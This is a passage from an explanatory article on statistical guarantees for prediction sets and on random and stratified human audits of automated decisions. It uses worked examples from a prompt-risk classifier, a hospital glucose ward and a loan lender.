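β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3),

where β is a setting that the designer chooses. The share of cases sent for labelling is 1/T^(1/3). With 32 thresholds and 8,000 cases, a person labels 5% of cases, but coverage could be 24 percentage points below β. With a million cases, a person labels 1% and the shortfall is at most 4.7 points.

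OCPQ performed better in tests than it was guaranteed to. Skalse and colleagues used it to sort prompts to a language model into one safe class and 13 types of risk. Users had disguised some of the harmful prompts, which reduced the underlying classifier's accuracy from 79% to 59%. OCPQ used labels for about 5% of the prompts, while ACI used labels for all of them. At similar coverage, OCPQ's prediction sets were larger than ACI's, but the gap was small given how many fewer labels OCPQ used.

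### Random audits

A company can apply the same principle without changing how it sets its intervals, by sending a random share of the machine's decisions to a person to check. Suppose a system makes 424 automated decisions a day, the same number as the glucose ward at a 90% target, but only an audit can reveal its errors. Auditing 5% of them adds 21 reviews a day. If the machine's error rate rises from 1% to 3%, the betting test needs about 230 audited cases to detect the change. Collecting them takes eleven days, during which the machine makes around 140 wrong decisions. Auditing 10% would halve both the wait and the number of wrong decisions made before detection, but would add another 21 reviews a day.

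Audits can be more frequent for some decisions than for others. A hospital might check 20% of decisions close to the gate's threshold and 2% of the rest. To estimate the total number of errors, it would count each error found near the threshold as five and each error found elsewhere as 50. This works only if every automated decision has some chance of an audit. Skalse and colleagues prove that choosing the audit rate case by case can't improve their guarantee against an adversary, though it may help with ordinary data.

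To audit declined loans, a lender has to approve some applicants it would have turned down. Suppose officers at the lender in the earlier example decline 200 of every 1,000 applicants. Approving a random 5% of those adds ten loans. If two default and the lender loses the full $10,000 on each, the audit costs $20,000, a fifth of the loss it was willing to accept across all 1,000 applicants. The lender also learns little about the other 190 from ten loans, so it would have to continue the audit for years.

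A hospital can randomise treatment only where doctors are unsure which action is better, because it can't withhold treatment that a patient clearly needs. Elsewhere, an audit can't supply the missing outcome, only a second opinion, which may be wrong. If reviewers misjudge 2% of cases, a machine with a true error rate of 1% will appear to be wrong in about 3% of audits. The betting test would then raise the alarm after about 230 audits although nothing had changed. The hospital therefore has to first measure how often its reviewers disagree with known answers, then test for a rise above that level. It should also hide the machine's decision from the reviewers to avoid automation bias.
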